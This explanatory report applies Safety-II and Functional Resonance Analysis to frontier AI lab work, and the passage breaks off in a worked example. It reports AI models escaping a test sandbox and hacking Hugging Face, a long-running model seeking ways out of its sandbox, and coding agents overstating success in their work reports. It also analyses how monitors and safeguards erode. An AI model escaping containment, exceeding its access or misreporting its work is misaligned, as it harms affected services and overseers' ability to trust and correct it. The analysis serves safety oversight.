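# Safety-II and Functional Resonance Analysis in Frontier AI Development

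## Safety-I, Safety-II and the work of a frontier lab

Safety-II is the view that an organisation should study how its work usually goes right as well as how it fails. Erik Hollnagel, a safety researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, coined the term and called the older practice of learning mainly from accidents Safety-I. Safety-II grew out of resilience engineering, a field that took shape in the 2000s and studies how organisations adapt to expected and unexpected conditions. The best-known tool for applying it is the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), in which analysts model a process as linked activities and examine how ordinary variations in those activities combine.

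A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its staff train models, evaluate them and decide whether to release them, and most of this work ends without known harm. One exception came in July 2026, when OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). What can a lab learn from uneventful training runs, evaluations and releases that it cannot learn from its incident reports?

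Those reports have a narrow purpose. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* was written to meet Californian and European rules. Under it, an inquiry begins when a monitor, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press flags a possible incident. Response teams then determine the root cause, scope and impact, and may write a retrospective. Nothing in this process prompts anyone to investigate an evaluation that finished on time with a plausible score.

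### Two definitions of safety

*From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper for hospitals (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), defines Safety-I as the condition in which there are as few adverse outcomes as possible. Managers who work to that definition respond when something goes wrong or when they judge a risk unacceptable. They look for the cause, then remove it or put a barrier in its way. This approach assumes that an analyst can understand a system by taking it apart and examining each piece, and that each piece either works or has failed. On these assumptions, people look like a hazard because they are the most variable pieces.

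The same paper defines Safety-II as a system's ability to keep working as intended when conditions change, so that as many outcomes as possible are acceptable. In this view, people are a resource because they supply the flexibility to adapt.

For a fixed number of evaluations, minimising failures (Safety-I) also maximises successes (Safety-II). The two targets differ when the number of evaluations can change. A lab that cancelled every evaluation would have no failures and no successes, which would meet the Safety-I target but not the Safety-II one. Because Safety-II counts successes, a lab has to be careful about what it treats as an acceptable outcome. Holding a model back can be the right decision, and if managers counted only launches as successes, Safety-II would become an argument for shipping.

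The definitions also differ in what managers can use as evidence. Under Safety-II, uneventful cases are data. Under Safety-I, a perfect record leaves nothing to measure, so managers struggle to show that their spending on safety achieved anything. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, the 2013 forerunner of the hospital paper, made the point about Safety-I for air traffic control just after the aviation industry's safest year on record.

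### The argument for studying normal work

Hollnagel and colleagues start from the claim that nobody can fully describe complex work in advance, because conditions vary too much and the work tends to change before anyone finishes describing it. Their examples come from medicine. An emergency doctor who read and applied all fifty pages of a headache guideline for every headache patient would have almost no time left for care, and some public health systems have more than 2,000 policies in force at once.

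Labs have the same difficulty. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a rewrite of its *Preparedness Framework*, which governs how it handles severe risks. The text mostly dated from 2023, and models were by then approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Small tasks can be underspecified too. In one internal test, described in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), two sets of instructions conflicted on where the model should post its results.

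People adjust how they work when the description doesn't cover a situation. The results are usually good enough, but the adjustments are approximate because the same shortages of time, information or equipment that force people to adjust also keep them from perfecting the adjustments.

In an invented example, an evaluator must score a new model on 500 programming tasks by Friday. Under the written procedure, she should run the test suite once and file the score. On Thursday, 40 tasks crash without a result because the test machines time out. The procedure covers finished runs and failed runs, but not a run that is only partly completed. She reruns the 40 tasks on another cluster with a longer time limit, merges the results and files the score on time.

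Work-as-imagined is work as plans, policies and managers describe it, in this case one run under one time limit. Work-as-done is work as people and systems carry it out, here two runs on two clusters with two time limits. Performance variability is the ordinary difference in when and how precisely a person or system does a task from one occasion to the next. For example, another evaluator with the same crash might leave out the 40 tasks or count them as failures.

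Such differences can matter. Say the model solved 207 of the 460 tasks that ran properly, and 30 of the 40 on the rerun:

| What the evaluator does with the 40 crashed tasks | Score |
|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 207 of 500, or 41.4% |
| Leaves them out | 207 of 460, or 45.0% |
| Reruns them with a longer time limit | 237 of 500, or 47.4% |

If the lab's threshold for adding safeguards is 46%, only the rerun triggers them. All three evaluators made defensible choices, and nobody at the release meeting could tell from the number alone which approach had produced it.

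Hollnagel and colleagues hold that success and failure come from the same adjustments, and that something that goes wrong today has usually gone right many times before. Investigators who see only the failure can therefore blame the wrong thing. Suppose a bad release decision traces back to a rerun. Investigators who had only the incident file might want to ban reruns. If they also knew that evaluators rerun crashed tasks every week, and that those scores hold up on later checks, they would look for what was different this time, perhaps that the reviewer had assumed the standard time limit. A lab can make that comparison only if somebody has studied the ordinary weeks, and being able to make it is the main benefit of studying them.

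OpenAI has reported a case that fits Safety-II. It built a model to work alone for long periods, and the persistence that let the model solve hard open problems also led it to look for ways out of its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. But the theory doesn't fully account for the case, because the white paper attributes adjustment only to people and treats technical components as things that work or fail. An AI agent is a technical component that improvises, so a lab has to study its models' adjustments as well as its employees', and it cannot assume that the models' adjustments serve its purposes.

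It is less clear how often harm comes from combined variability rather than from a plain fault. Hollnagel and colleagues write that combinations are the more common cause, but give no count. Later they write that most adverse events are relatively simple, or that people can treat them as simple without serious consequences. The two statements are barely compatible, and a lab can safely conclude little more from them than that some failures come from combined variability.

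The remaining premise is that far more events go right than wrong. If one event in 10,000 goes wrong, 9,999 go right, yet regulators and investigators concentrate on the one failure, and databases mainly record failures. Actual failure rates vary widely. The white paper puts failures in hospital care at between a few percent and 10 percent of inpatients, depending on how they are counted, while EUROCONTROL put the chance of being in a fatal accident on a commercial flight at about one in seven million. Frequent events are small and repetitive, which makes them easier to understand and change. Hollnagel and his co-authors see no reason to think that people learn the most from the most severe events.

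This reasoning suits evaluations, which labs run in large numbers, better than it suits major releases or the largest training runs, which are few. It also depends on which problems people have noticed. The evaluations OpenAI ran before deploying its long-running model missed behaviour that emerged only in limited internal use. Before that behaviour emerged, those evaluations would have counted as successes.

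### Three processes inside a lab

A **training run** is a long computation that turns data and practice tasks into a model. Researchers choose the data, the tasks and the scoring. Engineers start the run, keep the machines working and save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, often with software tools, and the training process makes the behavior that earned high scores more likely. Security staff isolate the machines, and automated monitors check the model's actions.

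OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the system pages the safety, security and research teams when a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In August 2026 the company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until smaller runs and evaluations had produced more evidence. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The training team hands the evaluators a checkpoint and, if the handover goes well, a record of what the monitors detected and the staff noticed.

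An **evaluation** is an attempt to find out what a model can do and how it behaves. For behaviour, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits, in which testers try to provoke misconduct. OpenAI first checks for dangerous capabilities with tests that approximate the danger and can be run at scale. A low score can help rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold. Because a high score does not prove that it has, the company also draws on expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to misuse the model or break its safeguards) and outside specialists.

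Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that outside evaluators often used to receive only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. In November 2026 Apollo, itself an outside evaluator, joined METR, Transluce and Goodfire in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, a pilot in which outsiders work from inside the company. Whoever runs the tests, the people who decide on release need the scores, a judgement about whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the evaluators' doubts about their own methods.

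A **release decision** is a lab's decision to deploy, delay, restrict or withdraw a model, whether for internal or public use. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. For models that fall under its governance framework, OpenAI also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. The decision-makers then tell the teams that run and monitor the deployed model who may use it and with which safeguards.

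Work also returns from later stages to earlier ones. When the long-running model misbehaved in internal use, OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from what staff had seen, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds commitments across labs to evaluate models during training, before deployment and after it, and to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. An evaluation can therefore inform decisions about whether to continue training, as well as decisions about release.

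Published accounts of these processes describe work-as-imagined. They give the rules and the responsible groups, but not what an evaluator does when the machines time out. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) used such accounts to model a generic lab that deploys an AI coding agent among its own staff. Its FRAM analysis suggested that routine variability could gradually weaken the calibration and independence of safeguards without any single control failing. The paper presents this as an illustration of the method, because a definitive assessment would need operational data that labs do not publish.

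### A modest claim and a strong one

The white paper makes one modest claim and one much larger one. The modest claim is that an organisation should study normal work as well as failures. Hollnagel and colleagues call Safety-I and Safety-II complementary, expect many existing methods to stay in use, and ask safety managers to devote some of their resources to events that go right. A lab could accept all of this without giving up any of its incident reviews.

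The strong claim is that safety management needs a new paradigm. In their epilogue the three researchers call for "something akin to a paradigm shift" and say that cause-effect models cannot explain the world. Elsewhere they write that managers cannot achieve safety by imposing constraints on normal work, although near the end they soften this to managing variability "rather than just constraining it". Provan, Woods and colleagues want safety staff to move towards Safety-II, but their paper *Safety II professionals* (2020) describes the confusion that has followed. Some writers treat Safety-I and Safety-II as incompatible, which leaves practitioners unsure when to enforce the plan and when to support colleagues who depart from it. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects that Safety-I is a caricature of her profession, and Dominic Cooper has criticised Safety-II for its lack of evidence.

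For a lab, the choice between the strong and modest claims has practical consequences as soon as something breaks. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI isolated its research workloads more strictly and reduced standing access privileges. These are Safety-I measures that constrain what staff and models can do. Anyone who accepts the strong claim has to be suspicious of such limits. Under the modest claim, the lab keeps them and also watches how researchers get their work done under the new restrictions, because people who have lost a convenient way of working will adjust to that too.

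## Choosing a process and recording how the work is really done

A lab that wants to know how its researchers work under new restrictions first has to decide which process to observe. *CARe QI* (2020), a handbook for hospitals that want to apply Safety-II, has four steps: set up the project, capture work-as-done, describe how staff cope in everyday work, and only then choose changes and ways to measure them.

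### Setting up the study

The process should recur often, because a study compares cases. Running the standard programming tests on each new checkpoint happens often enough, unlike releasing a flagship model, which happens only a few times a year. People also need some freedom to do the work differently. For *A Safety-II approach to learn from practice variation in the diagnostic process* (2025), Roos, Zwaan and colleagues chose patients at a Dutch emergency department who had abdominal pain, chest pain, breathlessness or fever. Those complaints have many possible causes, so doctors were likely to handle them differently.

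The boundary should be two events that anyone can find in the records. Roos and colleagues followed each patient from arrival until the hospital admitted them or sent them home. For the programming tests, the study could start when the training team hands over a checkpoint and stop when the release group receives the score. A wide boundary takes a lot of time to study. Even with a narrow one, the Dutch observers followed only 10 of the 15 patients they had planned for their first round, because each case took longer than they expected.

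Next, the team names the people who will use the findings, here the evaluators, the engineers who run the test machines and the release group. Roos and colleagues recruited 25 such people, including nurses, consultants and patient representatives, and 12 to 16 of them came to each discussion. Van Dijk, van Eikenhorst and Wagner (2026) had less success in *Enhancing team process improvement*, a study of how nine Dutch wards check patients' medication at discharge. Eight wards proposed or made improvements, but only one wrote them into an action plan. Some nurses thought the matter was the physicians' job. The pandemic was partly to blame, but a lab can avoid some of these problems if, before collecting data, it finds someone with the authority to change the procedure.

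The team collects the written procedure before the evidence of what happened, so that they can compare the two. In a lab, the procedure includes the policy, the test scripts with their default settings, and the instructions in the agents' prompts. Parts of it may be missing. On one ward in van Dijk's study, the protocol was so outdated that staff passed on their working arrangements by word of mouth.

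Roos and colleagues noted the exact time of every action on a standard form, turned each case into a timeline and compared the timelines. Two of the seven patients who went through triage had blood taken there, while others waited hours before anyone took a sample. An AI lab can build most of such a timeline from its logs and have people fill the gaps.

### Comparing sources of evidence

| Source | What it reveals | What it costs | How it can mislead |
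|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Reasons, worries, the history of a workaround | Staff time and hours of analysis | People may give the official version or forget routine steps |
| Observation | Interruptions, informal help, steps nobody thinks to mention | Many hours of a trained observer's time | People may act differently when watched, and observers see what they came to see |
| Documents | The intended process | Little | They may be out of date |
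| Machine logs | Commands, settings, reruns and their timing | Little to collect, more to interpret | They leave out conversations and reasons |
| Chat and ticket records | Requests, exceptions and disagreements as they arose | Searching and privacy review | They miss spoken agreements, and people write with readers in mind |
| Agents' transcripts and reports | Actions, results, stated plans | Little to store, much to read | The agent's own account may be incomplete or wrong |

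No single source is enough to show how work is really done. *Implementing resilience engineering for healthcare quality improvement using the CARE model* (Anderson, Ross and colleagues, 2016) describes a plan to combine observation and interviews in two units of a London hospital. Researchers would first watch the whole unit, then shadow staff at handovers and ward rounds, and then interview 15 people in each unit, starting with those they had observed. They would visit often so that staff got used to them, and two researchers would share the work to reveal differences in interpretation.

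Van Dijk and colleagues could not observe the work. They interviewed 63 people remotely and acknowledged relying on those people to be open and well informed. In *Room for resilience*, Weenink, Tresfon and colleagues (2023) combined 35 interviews with 67.5 hours of observation across six Dutch hospital teams, but still heard about practices they did not see.

### When AI agents do the work

An agent's actions are easier to record than a nurse's because the software around the agent, rather than the agent itself, logs each command as it runs. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines log analysis as covering the agent's inputs, execution and outputs. A team should therefore keep the task, the prompt, the available tools and the grader's verdict alongside the commands.

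The agent's closing report cannot replace the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the two in sessions where developers had used coding agents. In a collection of 5,851 sessions, reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to leave things out, but the reports also came to resemble the agent's original plan more closely as its actions moved away from that plan. This is a more serious problem for a study of this kind, because it made the reports least informative where work-as-done departed from work-as-imagined.

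Reports also contain errors. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports against records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. In a separate set of disputed claims, most overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database, but its code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run, and the user got the same errors as before. Both teams used the same public collection of coding sessions, so their results are not fully independent, and the rates inside a frontier lab may differ.

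Nobody can read every transcript, so labs will use models to search them, and those models need checking too. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge 99 claims that they also judged by hand. The model accepted 37 of the 63 claims that the human reader found unsupported. Yang and colleagues did better with a detector that checks each claim against the log, guided by a list of common kinds of misreporting. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, about 13 points more than a model simply asked to find unfaithful claims. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists as open questions how much such scanners vary between runs on the same logs and how much long transcripts degrade them. A careful team would run its scanner twice and read a random sample by hand.

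An agent's reasons are harder to establish than its actions. If someone asks an agent why it skipped a test, it generates an explanation that may not match the process that led to the action. Unlike a hospital studying its staff, a lab can restart the agent from a saved state 20 times, double the time limit in half of the runs, and compare how often it skips the test. This shows whether the time limit affects the behaviour without relying on the agent's explanation, although a model that recognises the replay as an evaluation may behave differently.

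### Classifying cases with the CARE model

A few weeks of recording how work is done produce far more material than anyone can use. Anderson and colleagues, mainly at King's College London, built the Concepts for Applying Resilience Engineering (CARE) model to decide what to look for. In the model, demand is what the work requires, such as the number of patients and the standard of care. Capacity is what the organisation has to meet that demand, including staff, equipment and procedures. Planners try to match the two in advance, and that intended match is work-as-imagined. In practice there are mismatches, and outcomes follow from how staff adapt to them.

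Outcomes then change the conditions for later work. After a run of good results, managers may conclude that a unit needs fewer staff and so reduce its capacity. An adaptation that works may become part of the written procedure, which staff will eventually have to adapt as well. Anderson and colleagues do not regard any adaptation as right or wrong in itself, because one that helps today may do harm in slightly different circumstances.

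Sanford, Lavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding complex work using an extension of the resilience CARE model*, added categories after 88.5 hours of observation on five London wards. They counted 365 mismatches, about four an hour, and could link 212 of them to an adaptation. The mismatches concerned equipment, staffing, communication, space, process (a procedure that is inefficient or impossible to follow) and workflow (an interruption that pulls someone away from a task). The adaptations were of three kinds:

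- **Extra-role performance:** someone helps with work outside their own duties.
- **Resource redistribution:** staff or equipment move to where the need is greater.
- **Process change:** staff change who does a task, how they do it or when.

Three invented lab cases, based on pressures that Carlucci and colleagues identified in their model of a generic lab, show how the classification works:

| What happened | Mismatch | Adaptation | Outcomes |
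|---|---|---|---|
| Agents submit twice the usual number of code changes while one of two reviewers is ill | Staffing | Process change (how): the other reviewer reads the agent's explanation first and opens only the files it flags | The changes go in on time, but the review is less independent |
| An evaluation needs a blocked software package tomorrow, and approval takes three days | Process | Process change (when): a security engineer grants access now and reviews it later | The evaluation finishes, but the access stays open for weeks |
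| A new model arrives overnight, and the monitor's alert settings no longer suit it | Equipment | Extra-role performance: a researcher reads transcripts in the evenings | She finds problems that the monitor missed, but her own project slips and nobody corrects the settings |

The outcomes column needs both good and bad effects. Sanford and colleagues described doctors who had no free computer on a ward round and wrote their notes on paper. The round went ahead, but the doctors had to type up the notes later, their colleagues waited for information, and the team could not look at scans during the round.

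Classifying a case takes judgement. For example, the second lab case would be a staffing mismatch if the person who approves software packages had been on leave. A second researcher independently coded a quarter of Sanford's field notes, and after discussion the two coders agreed more than 92% of the time on what counted as a mismatch or an adaptation. That figure doesn't cover the finer types within those two categories.

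A lab also has to record whether a person or an agent made each adaptation. If an agent had found its own way around the block on the software package, the table would look almost the same, but the security team would have a very different problem.

### Questions for a debriefing

Logs seldom show why a case went smoothly, and the people involved may not think there is anything to explain. *Debrief it all* (Bentley, McNamara and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulated emergency in which a team placed a child's breathing tube at the first attempt. The team leader saw no need to discuss it, but within five minutes a nurse explained that he and his colleagues found the equipment cart confusing, so they kept spare tubes in a nearby medication room. The hospital then changed the carts' layout and location.

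Facilitators easily miss such chances. In one training video that *Open-access healthcare debriefing videos need to incorporate more Safety-II learnings* discusses, the facilitator remarked that communication had been effective and the team agreed, but nobody asked what had made it so. A lab could use a short set of questions after an evaluation, adapted in part from Bentley's tool:

- Where did the written procedure not fit what you found?
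- What did you do to keep the work going, and who else knows about it?
- What did you need for that to work, and can you count on having it next time?
- When has a similar case gone badly, and what was different?
- What should the people who use this result know that the score does not show?

Debriefing is one of several options. Birkeli, Lindahl and colleagues (2025), in *Strategies and tools to learn from work that goes well*, found 16 such tools in healthcare, though few studies had looked at patient outcomes. The evidence for Bentley's tool is also limited. Teams covered an average of 21 topics in three debriefings with it, compared with 14 in the three before, but covering more topics does not necessarily make a debriefing more useful.

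### Why successes alone are not enough

The question about similar cases that went badly matters most, because studying only successes cannot show what distinguishes them from failures. Suppose a lab reviews 200 evaluations, in some of which staff reran crashed tasks with a longer time limit. Later checks confirmed the score in 150 evaluations, which count as successes, and overturned it in the other 50.

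| | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff reran crashed tasks | 120 | 40 | 75% |
| Staff did not rerun tasks | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Share with reruns | 80% | 80% | |

Reruns appeared in 80% of both the successes and the failures, so evaluations succeeded equally often with and without them. Someone who studied only the successes would miss this and might recommend reruns to everyone. If only 20 of the 50 failures had involved reruns, the success rates would have been 86% with them and 50% without. That difference would justify further study but wouldn't prove that reruns help, since evaluators might use them mostly on easy tests. Equal rates can also mislead if people save a useful workaround for the hardest cases. The sample therefore needs ordinary, difficult and failed cases, and the analyst should compare cases of similar difficulty.

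When failures are rare, it makes sense to study all of them and only a random sample of successes. This keeps the shares in the bottom row valid but distorts the success rates. If the team studied all 50 failures and 50 of the 150 successes, the apparent success rate for evaluations with reruns would drop to 50% only because of how the team chose its cases.

It is also best to choose cases before anyone knows how they turned out. On each observation day, Roos and colleagues approached the first suitable patient to arrive and looked up the diagnosis a week later. Of 40 first diagnoses, 15 had held up, 5 had proved wrong, and 20 remained unknown because the patients had gone home and not come back. Many of a lab's scores would likewise remain unverified because nobody goes back to check them. The lab should record these scores separately and recheck a random sample, instead of counting them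 all as successes.

### How such a study can go wrong

Staff will hide a workaround if they expect trouble for it. Weenink and colleagues studied how the six Dutch teams accounted for their work to each other and to management. Management relied mostly on indicator scores, which measured whether staff had registered an activity and seldom whether patients did better. On one ward, nurses had two hours to recheck a patient with worrying vital signs. One nurse explained that the computer recorded a failure if the patient was away having a scan when the time ran out. Managers there calculated scores for individual nurses, and a low score led to a talk about improvement. Nurses in the same hospital said that someone occasionally came to observe and tell them how to work, and that they went back to their own way five minutes after that person left.

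A lab that counted reruns per evaluator could expect similar results. The people running the study should keep names out of their notes and keep the notes away from line managers. But they cannot promise complete confidentiality, because an observer may find something dangerous, such as a disabled monitor. Staff should know before the study starts what an observer would have to report.

Removing accountability can also cause problems. In the operating rooms, team leaders did not have to report on whether staff counted the surgical instruments, and some staff concluded that the count was a low priority. They wanted managers to take more interest in how the work went. Weenink and colleagues suggest using scores to start a conversation about the care behind them. The teams they studied were motivated and the hospitals were already interested in Safety-II, so a less willing organisation may find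 this harder.

Managers can also do damage by turning a useful adjustment into a rule, because people may then have to follow it where it does not fit. Roos and colleagues made five changes to normal practice, including taking blood at triage, and conceded that reducing variation in this way is closer to Safety-I. But they set no standard for how often residents should confer with colleagues, which ranged from 3 to 22 exchanges per case, because complex cases may need more discussion. For reruns, a lab could require evaluators to report the time limit they used but let them decide whether to rerun.

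The records are sensitive. A list of exceptions to the sandbox rules would help staff see where the rules do not fit the work, but it would also show an attacker where to get in. For disclosure outside the company, Carlucci and colleagues recommend giving the public totals or redacted figures and giving a designated auditor the full data under confidentiality. A lab can apply the same idea internally by having a small team with clearance read the raw transcripts and pass on timelines without any exploit code, unreleased capabilities or personal data.

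## Building a functional resonance model, step by step

Timelines and debriefings show how individual cases went. With FRAM, analysts combine what they learned from many cases into one model of how the work usually succeeds, then examine what could happen when several parts of the work vary at once. Hollnagel published the first version in 2004 as the Functional Resonance Accident Model. According to *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a review of 193 publications, early users came to see it as a method for studying any complex work and changed the name.

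The model of a generic lab and its coding agent that Carlucci and colleagues published in June 2026 shows what each step produces.

### The four principles

FRAM starts from the equivalence of success and failure, the principle that work goes well and badly for much the same reasons. In his practical guide *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) concludes that analysts should model how the activity happens when it goes well, even if an accident prompted the study. The principle of approximate adjustments explains why the outcomes differ. People and organisations fit their work to the conditions they find, but seldom exactly.

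According to the principle of emergence, one activity seldom varies enough to cause an accident alone, or even enough for anyone to call it a failure. A bad outcome can come from a combination of small variations that has disappeared by the time investigators arrive. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) applies this to AI systems, where a convincing but mistaken answer can get past reviewers, reach publication and shape a decision even though nobody did their job badly.

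Functional resonance occurs when the everyday variability of several activities interacts to produce an effect far larger than the variability of any one activity would produce alone. The effect can be good or bad, and activities can also reduce one another's variability. The term comes from physics, where small pushes at the right frequency can make a structure swing violently. The analogy is loose, because FRAM analysts do not calculate a resonant frequency.

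### Setting the scope

Analysts first decide what they are studying and why. Patriarca, Di Gravio and Costantino (2017), in *A Monte Carlo evolution of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM)*, call this step 0 and ask analysts to choose between investigating an accident and assessing a risk. Accident investigators have a record of one course of events, while risk assessors have to consider the whole range of ways the work might go.

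Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary of their analysis around the company and assessed the risk of loss of control. By this they mean that people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes in time to prevent serious harm.

They also kept the model small, because a full one would have been too dense to read. They combined automated tests, human code review and deployment into a single activity, so the model cannot show how these parts affect each other, for example whether reviewers look less closely at code that has already passed the tests. Hollnagel suggests starting with four to six main activities and adding detail later, but *Framing the FRAM* finds no clear rule for when to stop. Judging that depends on analysts who know both the method and the work.

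### Functions and their aspects

A function is an activity that produces a result, and analysts name it with a verb phrase such as "to review code". A person, an organisation or a machine can perform it. Each function has up to six aspects:

| Aspect | Meaning | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | The developer's task prompt |
| Output | The result | Code changes and a written explanation |
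| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The developer has access to the code repository |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | A computing budget |
| Control | What guides or limits the function | The agent's standing instructions and sandbox settings |
| Time | Deadlines, durations and order | A deadline for finishing the change |

Unlike a precondition, an input starts the function. Access to the repository has to be in place, but the function doesn't start until the prompt arrives.

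A coupling exists when the output of one function is also an aspect of another. Analysts fill in the aspects, and a free program called the FRAM Model Visualiser connects the entries that match. It puts a red ring around any unmatched entry, because another function must use each output and supply every other aspect of a function under study. If analysts fill in only inputs and outputs, they get an ordinary flow chart. FRAM adds the other four aspects, which represent the conditions under which people and machines do the work.

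Foreground functions are those whose variability the analysts want to study. Background functions are those they treat as constant for as long as the activity lasts. A background function needs only an output or an input, so it marks the edge of the model. Carlucci and colleagues used four foreground functions and two background ones:

| Function | Who performs it | Outputs, and the functions that use them |
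|---|---|---|
| **Foreground** | | |
| To develop software using an AI agent | Developer | Task prompts and approvals, for the agent; a request to merge the code, for integration |
| To generate and execute code changes | AI agent | Code and explanation, for the developer; activity logs, for monitoring |
| To integrate changes into the codebase | Automated tests and human reviewer | Merged code, for monitoring and for the agent's next task |
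| To monitor and oversee agent activity | Automated monitor and human analyst | A risk score, for integration |
| **Background** | | |
| To provide infrastructure and compute | Platform engineers | Computing, file and network access, for the agent; logging tools, for monitoring |
| To set and maintain policies | Safety team, leadership and security staff | Permissions, coding standards, review rules and alert thresholds, for all four foreground functions |

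Every entry in this model has a partner, so the program's consistency check would find no errors. But nothing in the model starts the first task, because the developer's only input is code from the agent, and the agent cannot start without a prompt from the developer. Finding such gaps takes people who know the work. A lab could close this one by adding a background function such as "to assign a task".

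The finished model describes potential couplings, which are links that could matter on some occasion. To study a particular occasion, analysts build an instantiation, which contains only the couplings that were active at the time. *How to Build a FRAM Model* recommends first modelling everyday work with the help of people who do it, then using details of an event or scenario to create instantiations. In the general model, for instance, the monitor's risk score reaches the code reviewer. If the score takes half an hour but a developer merges a change ten minutes after the agent finishes, the score arrives too late to affect the decision, so the instantiation omits that link.

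### Describing how outputs vary

Analysts focus on the variability of outputs, because a function can vary internally without affecting anything else. In Hollnagel's simple scheme, an output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. A precise output meets the needs of the function that receives it. An acceptable one is usable after some adjustment, and an imprecise one needs checking or interpretation before anyone can rely on it.

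Precision therefore depends on the recipient. A two-line explanation from the agent may be enough for the developer who watched it work, but too little for a reviewer seeing the change for the first time.

In the lab model, a developer's approvals range from checking each action carefully to clicking approve by reflex. The agent's code ranges from sound to subtly insecure. Its explanation may mislead unintentionally, because the agent may mistake a necessary security check for a redundant one. Human review ranges from thorough to cursory. Automated tests vary less, but they miss problems that nobody wrote a test for.

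The monitor's main difficulty is timing. OpenAI and Anthropic both described monitoring that examines sessions after they finish, so even high coverage does not help a reviewer who has already approved the code. According to the documents that Carlucci and colleagues collected, OpenAI's monitor covered about 99.9% of internal coding traffic with a 30-minute delay, and Anthropic's process led to people reviewing roughly thirty summaries a week.

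Hollnagel distinguishes three sources of variability. In code review, variability can come from within the function, as when the reviewer is tired; from her surroundings, as when she faces a deadline; or from another function, as when she receives a confident explanation of faulty code. Only variability from another function travels along couplings, and it is the basis of functional resonance.

FRAM also assumes by default that people vary often and by a lot, organisations vary slowly but by a lot, and technology hardly varies. Carlucci and colleagues had to override the assumption about technology because their coding agent varied as much as a person, while working at the speed and scale of a machine and without the social accountability that restrains people. An analyst who kept the default would have treated one of the least predictable functions in the lab as constant. Hollnagel's guide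 permits such exceptions where analysts have reason to make them, but Carlucci and colleagues suggest that FRAM may need a formal category for functions that are neither human nor conventional technology.

### Combining variability across couplings

The analysts next follow the couplings and consider whether each receiving function would absorb or increase the variability that reaches it. Suppose a developer's prompt leaves out a security requirement. A reviewer with time to spare notices the omission and sends the change back, but one with a long queue approves it, and the omission enters the shared code, where the agent may later copy it.

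Integration is the critical point in the lab model because someone has to turn the developer's request, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules and the monitor's score into a single decision to accept or reject. Carlucci and colleagues describe four patterns of resonance, which they found by considering what would happen if several functions were at the acceptable end of their range at the same time. In such a case nothing has failed, but every function depends on another to make up the difference.

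**Safeguards drift together.** Over weeks and months, exceptions to the permissions pile up. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The review rules stay the same while the number of code changes grows, and nobody updates the agent's standing instructions after a model upgrade. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures (productivity, tiredness with false alarms, growing trust) push them all towards less control. A lab that believes it has several independent safeguards may find that the same problem now gets past all of them. To describe this, Carlucci and colleagues had to move policy-setting from the background to the foreground, because policies barely change during one coding task but can change a good deal over a year.

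**The lab upgrades the model before the safeguards.** A new model can suddenly change the agent's behaviour while the monitor's thresholds are still set for the old model, so staff have no gradual change to notice. This mismatch is most likely when a lab gives employees a model before finishing its tests or building new monitors.

The agent reads existing code before it writes more. Once reviewers merge its work, the agent will read that too, including any tests and documentation it wrote. If it tends to treat a certain security check as unnecessary, the tests that should catch the omission may gradually come to reflect the same assumption. Carlucci and colleagues call this codebase saturation.

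**The agent's explanation anchors the reviewer.** It comes with the code, so the reviewer learns what the code is supposed to do before working out what it does. She then tends to confirm the agent's account instead of forming her own. More time would not solve this, because even a careful reviewer starts from the agent's account.

The first pattern fits the definition of functional resonance best, since several functions vary at once and their effects add up. Saturation is a feedback loop that a single biased function can start. The upgrade and anchoring patterns mostly depend on one coupling, and an experienced engineer might have spotted them without a diagram. They are no less important to a lab for that, but finding them is weak evidence that FRAM is necessary.

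### Two checks that share their busy weeks

Basic FRAM has no arithmetic for combining variability. The following example adds simple arithmetic, with invented numbers, to show why a shared pressure matters.

Suppose a lab runs two checks for faults before each release. In quiet weeks each check misses 2% of faults, and in busy weeks each misses 40%. Half the weeks are busy, and faults are equally common in both kinds of week. In FRAM terms, the function "to set the release date" outputs a deadline, which is the time aspect of both checks. When the deadline is tight, both teams are busy.

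| | Missed by each check | Missed by both | Missed by both, per 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet weeks | 2% | 0.04% | 0.2 of 500 |
| Busy weeks | 40% | 16% | 80 of 500 |
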